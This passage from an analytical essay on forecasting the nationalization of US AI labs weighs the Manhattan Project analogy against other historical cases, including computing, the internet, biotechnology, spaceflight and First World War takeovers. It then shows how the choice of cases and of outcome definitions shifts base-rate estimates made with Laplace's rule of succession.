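In the public debate of 2026, views on nationalization did not divide neatly between people who used the Manhattan Project analogy and people who reasoned from other histories. If the analogy were what makes people expect or want nationalization, the two groups should mostly have disagreed.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of the military software company Palantir, warned early in the year that Silicon Valley would bring nationalization on itself if it took white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. His prediction, quoted by Futurism, is about political anger and doesn't depend on the Manhattan Project analogy. Altman has said that a government project to build AGI might be better, but that it didn't seem very likely "on the current trajectory". His stated reason, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman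 pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), is that an elected government should come before "unelected private companies".

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose turning both companies into government agencies if investors give up on them. This goes further than what Aschenbrenner predicts. They call AGI a "fanciful" goal, and their case for full state ownership doesn't depend on superintelligence, a race with China or a decisive weapon. They would model research on the national laboratories and data centers on water and electricity utilities, and they cite the long record of public institutions in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. The national laboratories include Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, which began in the Manhattan Project,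 so the proposal has a link to the project, but only as an origin of peacetime public science.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, shares Aschenbrenner's classification of AI but very little of his politics. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants to take it away from the "oligarchs" who own it. He also suggests that the labs may be building an extinction machine, committing fraud, or both. If they were only committing fraud, there would be no weapon to seize. His case for nationalization would then be less urgent, but its conclusion would be the same because he also makes arguments about jobs and popular sovereignty.

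Many readers took Ackerman's column for a bailout plan. In a longer version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) thanks one of them for telling him that France paid industry huge sums for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. Ackerman wants the government to pay nothing. He and these readers had different precedents in mind for "nationalization", so they disagreed about who would get the money.

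Opponents of government control choose their analogies just as freely. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, told conservatives that if they feared a central bank digital currency (electronic money issued by the state), they should fear a central government AI even more. The comparison suits that audience, which already dislikes the currency. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites the internet, where he thinks innovation flourished because entrepreneurs could experiment without asking permission. He also cites a century of American communications policy, in which licensing, price controls and protected monopolies caused markets to stagnate.

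Schneier and Sanders cite telecommunications as a success for public institutions, while Thierer cites it as a warning against government control. Both views could be right, since Schneier and Sanders are discussing research and Thierer is discussing regulation.

Thierer tries to show that government control went badly by listing cases in which the American government took control, including of the airwaves, broadcast licenses, and airline routes and fares. If Washington did that to earlier industries, a forecaster should raise the probability that it will regulate AI heavily, whether or not the results are good.

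People also draw opposite lessons from the Manhattan Project. An essay on Common Dreams uses it to argue against a government race for AI, because wartime secrecy silenced the scientists who objected and the threat from Nazi Germany had largely faded before the work was done. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the Manhattan Project and AI development polar opposites, because the government started the bomb project and oversaw all of it. According to another Common Dreams essay, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned in 2025 that treating AI like the Manhattan Project could backfire. They proposed a form of deterrence instead, adapted from the Cold War nuclear standoff.

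Knowing which past case these people cite would not help much in guessing where they stand. The group is small and not a random sample. Most of them are also arguing about what the government should do, and advocates pick history that supports their case. Only Karp and Altman were estimating what the government will do, and neither relied on the Manhattan Project in the remarks above.

### Which comes first, the analogy or the conclusion

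The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the same question in a real decision, the American intervention in Vietnam in 1965. In *Analogies at War* (1992), he concluded that historical parallels influenced the decision, contrary to skeptics who had argued that officials decide on other grounds and then pick a parallel to sell the policy. He based this partly on officials' use of the parallels in private as well as in speeches, and partly on how the parallels helped to explain which option they chose. The Korean War suggested to officials that American troops could stop a communist advance, but also that China might enter the war if Washington pushed too hard. President Johnson's gradual escalation fits both lessons better than heavy bombing from the start would have.

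Khong's method suggests looking at a forecast's details, because an analogy often adds some that the forecaster's other reasons don't explain. Aschenbrenner's worry about spies explains why researchers would work in secure rooms, but not why they would all move to one place or why he signs off with "See you in the desert, friends."

He also says he would almost never advocate heavy government involvement in technology or industry, and that he applied the same view to AGI until he joined an AI lab. He says what he saw at OpenAI persuaded him that the government had to be involved. He seems to have chosen the Manhattan Project analogy after reaching that conclusion, and probably based much of his picture of a government AGI project on it. The analogy seems to have made his conclusion more specific than his other evidence allows.

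Richard Neustadt and Ernest May (1986), in *Thinking in Time*, offered officials a routine for resisting a tempting parallel. Officials first write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation, and then list how it resembles and differs from the past case. In one example, swine flu at an Army base in 1976 reminded health officials of the 1918 pandemic. The Ford administration vaccinated about 40 million people, but the expected epidemic did not occur.

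One known fact in Aschenbrenner's forecast is that private companies lead AI development. It is unclear whether superintelligence is close and whether it would decide a war. He presumes that officials in 2027 will respond much as Roosevelt's officials did. Under the routine, the analogy is therefore a presumption, and the table of premises also lists most of it as presumed.

Forecasters can also rely on a famous case without noticing. In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described availability, a mental shortcut in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A forecaster who thinks of the Manhattan Project at once, but has to work to remember how the US government treated the early computer industry, may conclude that states usually take over strategic technologies.

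Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number one starts from. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. Someone who reads that the government project will begin by 2027 or 2028, and cautiously moves the date to 2030, may be making the same mistake.

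Listing many past cases before making an estimate helps against availability bias, but it does less against anchoring. The better precaution against anchoring is for forecasters to write down their own date and probability before reading anyone else's.

Readers can't tell from an essay whether its writer took either shortcut, because the writer may have chosen a famous case simply to reach them. Researchers could learn more from an experiment in which they give one group of forecasters a short history of the Manhattan Project, another a short history of the internet, and a third nothing, and then ask all of them for the probability of nationalization. To measure anchoring separately, they could show some people in each group an arbitrary percentage before asking.

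### How common the nuclear comparison is

Gibbons writes that the nuclear comparison appears to have won out over at least fifty others. Experts and officials "regularly" apply it to superintelligence, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. These are impressions, and a forecaster who wants to know how far the analogy has influenced other forecasts would need to count the ones that rely on it.

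Hatz's review covers 43 works that are mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "nuclear governance", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation", and then followed up their reference lists. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, and those that made no recommendations.

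The works fall into four groups, covering the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. They often cite the same similarities between AI and nuclear technology, including military importance and the scale of possible harm. They also often cite the same differences, such as the leading role of private companies in AI, whereas the state controlled nuclear technology early on.

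Hatz mainly defends the comparison against critics who think AI and nuclear technology are too different. Researchers take concepts such as deterrence from nuclear history, learn from its failures, and use its boldest proposals to widen the range of policies that people will discuss. These uses don't require the two technologies to be much alike. For example, the Baruch Plan of 1946, a failed American proposal for international control of atomic energy, can teach negotiators something about how rivals react to an unequal offer.

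That defense doesn't apply to forecasting. A prediction that the US government will treat AI labs the way it treated atomic physics is only as reliable as the resemblance between the two situations. Hatz also cites a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the researchers in the review, that the nuclear precedent is a sample of one.

The review also can't show how common the analogy is, and Hatz doesn't use it that way. All 43 works draw on nuclear history because Hatz selected them for doing so. The review would look the same whether researchers had published 500 works on AI governance, of which 43 is about 9 percent, or 5,000, of which it is less than 1 percent. The selection rules probably affect the balance of opinion too, since an article that briefly dismissed the comparison could be excluded for not engaging with a nuclear case.

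The 43 works are also about how to govern AI, and few of them would be forecasts of nationalization. To find out how often such forecasts depend on the Manhattan Project analogy, someone would have to collect them using criteria that don't refer to nuclear weapons, and then record every past case each forecaster uses.

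## Check the cases left out: computing, the internet, biotechnology and space

Forecasters can test the Manhattan Project analogy against computing, the internet, biotechnology and spaceflight, though biotechnology has the weakest military link. For each, they can ask who paid for the first development, who owned the result, what the government kept secret, what it reserved for itself, and when private firms took the lead.

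These four cases aren't a random sample. Most were chosen because they are famous, and all are American, so they are weak evidence of what China would do. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for the research organization RAND, similarly chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people already wanted to copy how governments had handled them.

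### Computing

The US Army paid for ENIAC, the first American electronic digital computer, because its staff couldn't calculate artillery firing tables fast enough. *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) dates the first contract with the University of Pennsylvania to June 5, 1943. It paid $61,700 for six months of research. Nine supplements to the contract raised the total to $486,804.22, about 1/4,500 of what the Manhattan Project cost. The Army took ownership of the finished machine on July 25, 1946, according to Hagley, a business history museum and library.

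Until early 1946, ENIAC resembled a tiny Manhattan Project, with public money, wartime secrecy and a state-owned result. The government then announced the machine to the press on February 14, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Brief History of the ENIAC Computer*. That summer the Army and Navy sponsored eight weeks of lectures on how to design a better one. Snyder's *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry* (1977) reports that people from 20 organizations in government and industry attended. On August 1, in the middle of the course, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which made bomb design a state secret.

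Patent ownership also differed. DuPont had given its plutonium patents to the government, but ENIAC's designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, applied for their own in 1947. They also started a computer company, which the office-machine maker Remington Rand bought in 1950.

The government was still the industry's main source of money. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) puts its share of all computer funding at roughly three-quarters between 1945 and 1960. But no one was in overall charge. The Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the nuclear weapons laboratories each backed their own machines. The National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, built its own computer when a commercial one was late, and finished it in 1950. The bureau hoped to become the government's center for computing, but it lost much of its research money in the mid-1950s,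 partly because of a political fight over battery additives.

The largest of these programs was SAGE, a network of radars and computers for detecting Soviet bombers. The Air Force completed it in 1963 at an estimated cost of $8 billion to $12 billion, more than twice the cost of the Manhattan Project after adjusting for inflation. IBM built 56 computers for SAGE, earned over $500 million, and had 7,000 to 8,000 employees working on it at the peak. IBM then used what it had learned to sell American Airlines a reservation system. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had developed a new kind of computer memory with Navy and Air Force money, and collected $25 million in royalties when manufacturers used the memory in products for other customers.

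SAGE counts against Aschenbrenner's assumption that military importance determines who runs development. Officials thought the system might decide whether American cities survived a nuclear war and spent heavily on it, yet they left the computer industry in private hands. The National Research Council dates the industry's independence from government money to the early 1960s, about twenty years after the ENIAC contract. The change was gradual, and federal contracts still paid for about 35 percent of IBM's research and development in 1963.

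The government was mostly a customer in the development of computer chips. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments made the first integrated circuit in 1958, and Robert Noyce worked out how to manufacture one at Fairchild Semiconductor, a venture-backed start-up. Early chips cost too much for most buyers. Figures in History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* show how fast that changed.

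| Year | Total US shipments | Federal purchases | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

Most of the early chips went into guidance computers for the Apollo spacecraft and the Minuteman nuclear missile. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, a page on the first uses of chips, Apollo bought 200,000 of them at $20 to $30 each. In 1962 the government was the only customer for chips, and its missiles depended on them, but it didn't buy the manufacturers. Its purchases then grew almost thirtyfold in six years, while its share of the market fell by nearly two-thirds.

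Glickman, in *AI and Tech Industrial Policy*, writes that by the late 1970s civilians were buying far more chips than the military. The Pentagon's research agency tried to become independent of the big commercial factories, failed, and came to rely on civilian firms. Glickman would object to calling this government withdrawal, because federal contracts, subsidies and trade policy continued to shape the industry. She is right about that influence, but nationalization would mean government control, and these measures amount to purchasing and regulation.

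Matthew Hersch, a historian of science at Harvard, goes further, saying in an interview in *Funding the future* (Haddad, 2026) that the digital electronic computer "would not exist" without American government support. This may overstate the American role, since British engineers had working machines in the 1940s, although they too relied heavily on public money. If Hersch is right, computing is an even better counterexample to the bomb, because the government was indispensable to both technologies but kept only the bomb.

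### What the government kept in computing

Code-breaking stayed with the state, but during the war the Navy hired firms such as Eastman Kodak and National Cash Register to build secret machines for it. Snyder writes that several contractors refused more of this work after 1945 because their staff needed security clearances and they saw little profit in it. So in January 1946, former Navy code-breakers and their business partners set up a private company, Engineering Research Associates, and the Navy gave it a standing contract. The National Research Council calls this effectively a privatization of the Navy's wartime cryptography organization.

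The company delivered a general-purpose computer called ATLAS to the code-breakers in December 1950, and soon offered a civilian version. The NSA, which took over American code-breaking in 1952, describes itself as a "silent partner" of the computer industry. The NSA and IBM developed a machine called HARVEST, which the agency used from 1962 to 1976. The agency decided what the machines were for, operated them and kept the results, while IBM continued to sell computers to other customers.

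Britain was more secretive about its wartime code-breaking computers, the Colossus machines. Hersch says the British destroyed them in 1945, but according to the BBC's *How GCHQ built on a colossal secret*, they broke up eight of the ten and kept two for their signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. The secrecy lasted for decades and caused problems. When GCHQ later had two companies each build half of a machine called Oedipus, the halves didn't fit together.

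The US government also tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. It treated encryption software as a munition under its export rules until 1996, although banks had needed the technology since the 1970s. It dropped most of the remaining restrictions in 2000. The government could keep its own code-breaking secret for decades, but it could not do the same with mathematics that university researchers had published.

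AI's own history is a partial precedent. Defense agencies paid for early experiments with neural networks in the late 1950s, as Haddad notes, and Glickman writes that the federal government supplied most of the money for AI research until recently. The leading work then moved to private labs, much as it had in computing. People who forecast nationalization are therefore predicting that the government will reverse this move.

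### The internet

The internet began as ARPANET, a research network sponsored by the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Defense Department created in 1958 after the Soviet satellite Sputnik embarrassed it. A private firm, Bolt Beranek and Newman, won a contract of about $1 million to build the switching equipment. The first two sites exchanged a message in October 1969. The government owned the network and leased the lines from AT&T.

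ARPA kept very little of this secret. Researchers published the technical rules so that anyone could connect a new kind of computer. In the early 1970s Lawrence Roberts, the ARPA official in charge, tried to interest AT&T in taking over the network, but AT&T declined. The Pentagon did move the military sites to a separate network in 1983, and it still runs closed networks for classified traffic. It controls who may connect to those networks but buys the equipment from ordinary suppliers.

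The civilian side passed to another agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research. In 1985 NSF set up NSFNET to connect universities to five supercomputer centers, and it spent about $200 million on the program over ten years. Merit, a nonprofit run by Michigan universities, operated the network with IBM and the telephone company MCI as partners. NSF barred ordinary commercial traffic from the backbone, the high-capacity lines that joined the regional networks, so companies that wanted to sell internet access built their own.

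NSF then planned its exit. It circulated a draft plan in 1992, asked for bids in May 1993, and early in 1994 chose Sprint, MFS Datanet and Bellcore to run the points where commercial networks would exchange traffic (Merit Network, *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service*, 2019). MCI got a contract for a separate high-speed research network. NSF shut down the old backbone at midnight on April 30, 1995 (National Science Foundation, *NSFNET Backbone Decommissioned*, 1995). The internet had 16 million users that year (Kende, *Happy Birthday, Backbone*, 2015).

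The government kept its oversight of internet domain names the longest. In 1998 the Commerce Department made an agreement with a new nonprofit, ICANN, to oversee their registration, and the department gave up its remaining supervision in 2016. Private firms had already taken the lead about 26 years after the first ARPANET message.

Anyone who expects nationalization can fairly discount this case, because officials gave the internet away before they knew how much it would matter. Klee Dienes, who managed MIT's web server in 1992, told Haddad that its success "really wasn't a sure thing", and no general in 1995 thought that owning the backbone would win the next war. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects officials to understand exactly what they have when superintelligence is near. The internet shows that the American government can give up a technology it owns outright, but not that it would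 give up one it feared.

The outcome also depended on the country. In France, the state telephone monopoly opened its own network, Minitel, early in the 1980s and handed out terminals to many homes at no charge. Before 1990, banking, shopping and train bookings were all possible on it, and it had reached millions of people. The French government kept control of its network for longer than the US government did, though it had no military reason to.

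### Biotechnology

Genetic engineering began in university laboratories. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, showed they could cut a gene out of one organism and make it work in a bacterium. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, provided most of their funding. The universities owned the patent, licensed it to hundreds of companies, and earned about $255 million before it expired in 1997.

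Scientists worried about safety before the government did. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. NIH issued federal guidelines based on this principle in June 1976.

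The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money. In 1977, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to cover private companies too, but none passed. Companies mostly followed the rules voluntarily. So in 1976, when private firms were starting to use a technology that the government's own experts considered possibly dangerous, the government responded by putting conditions on its grants.

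Boyer and a young investor, Robert Swanson, founded Genentech in April 1976, about two months before the guidelines came out. The company's scientists and their partners made human insulin in bacteria in 1978. Genentech went public in 1980, the same year the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent a living organism they had engineered. The company's insulin reached patients in 1982. Private firms were leading the commercial side of the field within a decade of the first experiment, much sooner than in computing. Public money remained important in research and later sometimes went directly to companies. Haddad reports that a Pentagon program funded Moderna's work on infectious diseases years before Covid.

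Biological weapons have a separate history. The United States started a secret program in 1943 at Camp Detrick in Maryland, and the federal government owned the laboratories, test sites and stockpile. President Nixon ended the offensive program in November 1969, more than three years before the Cohen and Boyer experiment, so the government never had to decide whether to use genetic engineering in an active weapons program.

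The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its own program in secret, under a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the program was from a defector in 1989. The US government still didn't take over the American biotechnology industry, although a rival had turned the same science into weapons. This case is closer to the situation Aschenbrenner describes than anything in the history of the internet. The comparison is imperfect because the United States had by then renounced biological weapons and didn't want to win that race.

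The US government has kept a limited role in biotechnology. It does classified research on defenses against biological attack. Developing a biological weapon has been a federal crime since 1990, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens have had to register since 2002. From 2014 to 2017, the government also paused new funding for experiments that might make some viruses more dangerous. A forecaster who relied only on biotechnology would expect the government to license the most hazardous AI work, run a small secret defensive program, and leave nearly everything else privately owned.

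### Space

Spaceflight gives more support to people who expect a government takeover. The Army launched the first American satellite in January 1958, on a rocket developed from one of its missiles. Congress created NASA, the civilian space agency, later that year. In 1966, NASA received 4.4 percent of federal spending, more than four times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year, and most of the money went to contractors. Apollo shows that the federal government can run another crash program on the Manhattan Project's scale in peacetime. Unlike the Manhattan Project, Apollo was public from the start, and Congress passed no law making space a state monopoly.

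The most important secret was photography from orbit. President Eisenhower approved a spy satellite called Corona in February 1958, and the government disguised the launches as a scientific program named Discoverer. Lockheed built the spacecraft and Eastman Kodak made the film. After many failures, an Air Force plane caught the first capsule of film in August 1960 as it came down by parachute. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites, dates from 1961, but the government didn't admit it existed until 1992. In 1995 President Clinton released more than 860,000 of the early pictures.

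Communications satellites were private almost immediately. In July 1962, AT&T launched its own satellite, Telstar, on a rocket it paid NASA for. Congress didn't want AT&T to dominate the business, so in August it created a company, Comsat, to handle international satellite traffic. Private investors owned Comsat, but the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. This put Comsat somewhere between a state project and an ordinary firm. Congress could charter a similar company if it wanted some control over AGI without buying the labs.

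Private firms took much longer to take the lead in space launch. For 25 years, a company that wanted a satellite in orbit had to go through the government, which bought rockets from private manufacturers and ran the launches itself. Congress set up a licensing system for private launches in 1984, but NASA's space shuttle still took most of the customers at subsidized prices until the *Challenger* accident of January 1986 led President Reagan to remove most commercial cargo from it. McDonnell Douglas made the first licensed commercial launch to orbit in August 1989. SpaceX reached orbit in 2008 with a rocket it had developed itself, and in 2020 NASA astronauts flew to the space station on a SpaceX capsule. The shift took between 30 and 60 years, depending on which of these events counts as taking the lead.

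The government still operates its own spy satellites, but a 1992 law allowed private companies to sell detailed pictures from orbit. The first commercial satellite that could show objects a meter across was launched in 1999. The companies' licenses let officials restrict photography in a crisis. State ownership doesn't have to exclude anyone. The government owns GPS and the military runs it, but everyone may use it for free. Haddad cites a 2019 study that estimated the benefit of GPS to American companies at $1.4 trillion.

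Spy satellites are the strongest example of lasting government control over a technology other than nuclear weapons. Together with code-breaking machines and classified networks, they suggest a narrower forecast than Aschenbrenner's, in which the government itself secretly operates some of the most capable AI systems for intelligence and war. Private companies would build those systems under contract, as Lockheed and IBM did, and keep selling other systems to the public. Someone who finds the bomb a poor analogy could still consider this forecast likely.

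### The B-29, from the same war

The B-29 bomber is a useful comparison to the atomic bomb because the United States developed both during the same war and under the same president, and B-29s dropped the two bombs used on Japan. Historians usually put the plane's cost at about $3 billion, compared with $2.2 billion for the Manhattan Project. Boeing signed a contract for the first prototypes in 1940 and flew one in September 1942, the month Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project. The United States built nearly 4,000 B-29s.

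The contrast between a "government project" and "private industry" overstates the difference between the Manhattan Project and the B-29 program. Boeing assembled B-29s in Washington State and Kansas, Bell in Georgia and Martin in Nebraska. Bell and Martin built Boeing's design because the Army needed more planes than one company could make. Private firms ran the plants in both programs, but the federal government owned Oak Ridge and most of the B-29 factory space, which it had also financed. Firms could in theory refuse a contract, but under a 1940 law the president could order a manufacturer to accept military work and take over its plant if it refused.

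The main difference came after the war. Congress reserved atomic weapons and the plants used to make them for the state, but it passed no similar law for bombers. Boeing built the Stratocruiser, an airliner with the B-29's wings, and airlines were flying it by 1949. An observer in 1944 who knew about both programs, but looked only at spending, factory ownership and military importance, would have had trouble predicting that the government would keep one industry and not the other.

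A forecaster can cite the B-29 as a rival precedent to the Manhattan Project to show that private industry can deliver a decisive weapon, but not to show that the government stayed out. Officials chose the product, paid for the factories and bought every plane. If AI development followed the same pattern, the labs would keep their owners, but the Pentagon would have enormous influence over what they built until the emergency ended.

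### The takeovers that critics leave out

People who argue against the Manhattan Project analogy can be selective too. In the First World War, the US government took over the railways, the telephone system and radio, all of which private companies had built and were running. In this respect, these cases resemble the AI labs more closely than the Manhattan Project does. A list of only computers, aircraft and the internet leaves them out, which makes it look as though the government leaves private industry alone except where nuclear weapons are concerned.

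The railways were the first big industry on land to come under federal control. They were badly congested in the winter of 1917, and President Wilson took them over on December 28. His treasury secretary, William McAdoo, ran competing lines as one system, pooled their freight cars, and set wages and rates. Shareholders kept their shares, and the government guaranteed the companies an annual payment based on their average income over the three years to June 1917. McAdoo wanted to extend federal control for five years after the war, and the railway unions campaigned for permanent public ownership. Congress refused both and returned the lines to the companies on March 1, 1920.

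The Post Office took over the telephone and telegraph companies at the start of August 1918, with about three months of the war left. Postmaster General Albert Burleson had long wanted the government to own them. He raised rates, faced a strike by telephone operators, and returned the companies to private control a year later.

Radio is the most interesting of the three for a forecast about AI. It was a young technology with few large firms, the Navy thought it vital, and a British parent controlled the leading company, American Marconi. In April 1917 the Navy took over the commercial stations it could use and closed others, along with all amateur stations. In 1918 it went beyond temporary control and bought Federal Telegraph's stations and patents, as well as most of American Marconi's coastal stations. Navy leaders then asked Congress for a permanent naval monopoly of radio. A House committee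 held hearings in December 1918, a month after the armistice, and shelved the bill.

After the government's attempt at a monopoly failed, the Navy settled for a private national champion. It encouraged General Electric to buy out American Marconi, and in October 1919 General Electric formed the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). RCA's charter limited foreigners to 20 percent of the shares, and an admiral attended its board meetings on behalf of the government. Few forecasters who expect soft nationalization mention RCA, though it is a very strong precedent for their view.

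The Second World War suggests that the government does not take over strategic industries in every big war. By then the law allowed the president to take over broadcasters and telephone lines in wartime, but Roosevelt left the radio networks and AT&T's telephone system in private hands. His administration did seize dozens of factories and mines, mostly to end strikes, and the railways for about three weeks in the winter of 1943–44. Truman tried to do the same with the steel mills during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court stopped him in 1952.

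These episodes raise the probability of a takeover in a major war, because they show that the US government can seize an existing industry within months and run it while private investors still own it. They also lower the probability that the government would keep the industry, since it returned the railways to their owners after 26 months, the telephones after a year, and the last of the radio stations within three years. The episodes provide little support for a peacetime takeover, which Aschenbrenner's forecast would require if the competition with China stayed short of war.

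### In what sense the bomb is the one clear case

The bomb is the only case here in which Congress reserved a new technology for the state by law in peacetime, and Congress has kept the central part reserved ever since. This did not involve seizing an existing industry. Washington also paid for other technologies, kept them secret or built them in its own factories. Spy satellites are the closest parallel, but the government controlled them mostly through secrecy and licensing, and it eventually let private competitors in.

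A forecaster should therefore cite the bomb only as evidence that a government may permanently forbid private ownership of a weapon it considers decisive. The First World War takeovers are better evidence that it may seize private firms in an emergency. Aschenbrenner needs some of both, because he predicts that the government will take control of existing companies and then keep the military uses permanently. None of these cases combines the two. Radio came closest, but Congress rejected permanent government control.

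The table below uses the earlier scale of state control. The first date is when the government's main involvement began, and a research grant counts as purchasing because the university could have turned it down. Military and civilian uses have separate rows where their histories diverged. The number of rows depends on a judgment about how finely to divide the cases, so the share of rows in each category isn't yet a probability.

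| Case | At the start | Thirty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons (1942, 1972) | State ownership, with contractors running the plants | State monopoly |
| Nuclear power reactors (1946, 1976) | State monopoly | Regulation |
| Computers (1943, 1973) | Purchasing | Purchasing and light regulation |
| Code-breaking machines (1946, 1976) | State ownership, with private builders | State ownership, with private builders |
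| Internet (1969, 1999) | State ownership | Light regulation |
| Genetic engineering (1973, 2003) | Purchasing | Regulation |
| Biological weapons (1943, 1973) | State ownership | Offensive program closed |
| Space launch (1958, 1988) | State ownership | Mostly state ownership, with private launches legal under license |
| Spy satellites (1960, 1990) | State ownership, with private builders | State ownership, with private builders |
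| Communications satellites (1962, 1992) | Regulation, including a federally chartered company | Regulation |
| Heavy bombers (1940, 1970) | Purchasing, with many state-owned plants | Purchasing |
| Railways (1917, 1947) | State direction | Regulation |
| Telephones (1918, 1948) | State direction | Regulation |
| Radio (1917, 1947) | State direction, with some state ownership | Regulation |

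## Calculate how the choice of cases changes the forecast

Turning those cases into a probability takes care, because the raw frequency in a small sample can imply a certainty that the evidence doesn't justify. A forecaster who knows only about the bomb has seen one takeover in one case, a rate of 100 percent, while one who knows only about computing, the internet, biotechnology and spaceflight has seen none in four, a rate of zero.

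The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a formula in the eighteenth century, the rule of succession, that avoids this problem. If k of n past cases had the outcome, the chance that the next case will have it is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace assumed that the outcome has a fixed but unknown long-run frequency, and that before seeing any cases we should treat every frequency from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The formula gives the average of those frequencies, weighted by how likely each one is after we see the cases. This has the effect of adding two imaginary cases to the record, one with the outcome and one without.

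The calculations in this section illustrate how far a forecast moves when one assumption changes. The results are not estimates of what will happen to AI companies. Initially, "takeover" means that Congress reserved the core of a technology for the state by law. This use of the word is loose, because there was no private bomb business to take over, but people usually have this outcome in mind when they cite the Manhattan Project.

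| Cases counted | Takeovers | Simple share | Rule of succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bomb alone | 1 of 1 | 100% | 67% |
| The bomb, computing, the internet, biotechnology and space | 1 of 5 | 20% | 29% |
| The same list without the bomb | 0 of 4 | 0% | 17% |

Leaving out four cases more than doubles the forecast, from 29 to 67 percent. Leaving out the bomb cuts it to 17 percent.

Much of the 67 percent comes from Laplace's starting point. The formula gives 50 percent with no cases, so adding the bomb only raises the forecast from 50 to 67 percent. A forecaster who thinks takeovers are rare could start from 10 percent and still give that opinion the weight of two cases. The formula then becomes (k + 0.2) / (n + 2), and the three answers fall to 40, 17 and 3 percent. The forecast therefore depends heavily on both the choice of cases and the forecaster's opinion before looking at them.

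### Keep the cases and change the outcome

Now suppose that two forecasters agree to use all five cases but disagree about what they are counting.

| Outcome | Cases that qualify | Rule of succession |
|---|---|---|
| The state took over an existing private industry | 0 of 5 | 14% |
| Congress reserved the core of the technology for the state | 1 of 5 | 29% |
| The state led the first development | 3 or 4 of 5 | 57% or 71% |
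| The state paid for much of the early work | 5 of 5 | 86% |

The atomic bomb, the internet and spaceflight qualify as state-led. Computing is debatable, because the Army paid for ENIAC and owned it, but university engineers designed it. Whether computing counts as state-led changes the forecast by 14 percentage points.

The forecast ranges from 17 to 67 percent depending on which cases are chosen. Changing the definition gives a range of 14 to 71 percent, even without the last row, so the definition matters at least as much as the choice of cases.

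A forecaster can easily switch rows without noticing. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes the lack of state involvement in AI as a departure from nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. Counting all three as cases of involvement would give 80 percent. But involvement is a weaker outcome than nationalization. Private companies owned most of the American telephone system while the government regulated it. The 80 percent would therefore be the probability that the government will be involved in AI somehow, which hardly anyone disputes.

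In the largest count of this kind, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney examined 35 American innovations in five reference classes. They counted a project as government-led if the government controlled its development and possessed the result. The government led 78 percent of the megaprojects (those costing more than 0.1 percent of GDP), 63 percent of the ambitious scientific and engineering projects, 57 percent of the dual-use technologies, 40 percent of the general-purpose technologies (those used across most of the economy, such as electricity) and 23 percent of past AI developments. Advanced AI plausibly belongs to all five classes, so a forecaster could defend any figure from 23 to 78 percent without misstating the history.

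The workshop's participants could set their own weights for the classes in an interactive tool. Equal weights gave a forecast of 59 percent, with a 90 percent range from 21 to 88. Eight of the eleven participants said the historical data had led them to raise their forecasts, yet the group's final forecast was 34 percent. Participants' first answers closely predicted their final ones. They seem to have treated the history as one consideration among several, which is reasonable given how wide the range was.

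One participant pointed out that the data included no cases of nationalization. If none of the 35 innovations involved it, the rule of succession gives a probability of 1/37, or about 3 percent, close to the group's 4 percent. So the same data supports 59 percent for a government-led project and 3 percent for nationalization.

### Weight the cases by similarity

Counting each case once treats the first genetically engineered bacteria and the atomic bomb as equally informative about AGI, which few people believe. A forecaster can instead weight each case by its similarity to AI, scale the weights so they add up to one, and sum the weights of the cases that had the outcome.

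When the outcome is a legal monopoly, only the bomb counts, so the weighted frequency equals the bomb's weight. The results below split the remaining weight equally among the other four cases.

| Weight on the bomb | Weight on each other case | Weighted frequency | Effective number of cases | Rule of succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 20% | 5 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 50% | 3.2 | 50% |
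| 0.8 | 0.05 | 80% | 1.5 | 63% |

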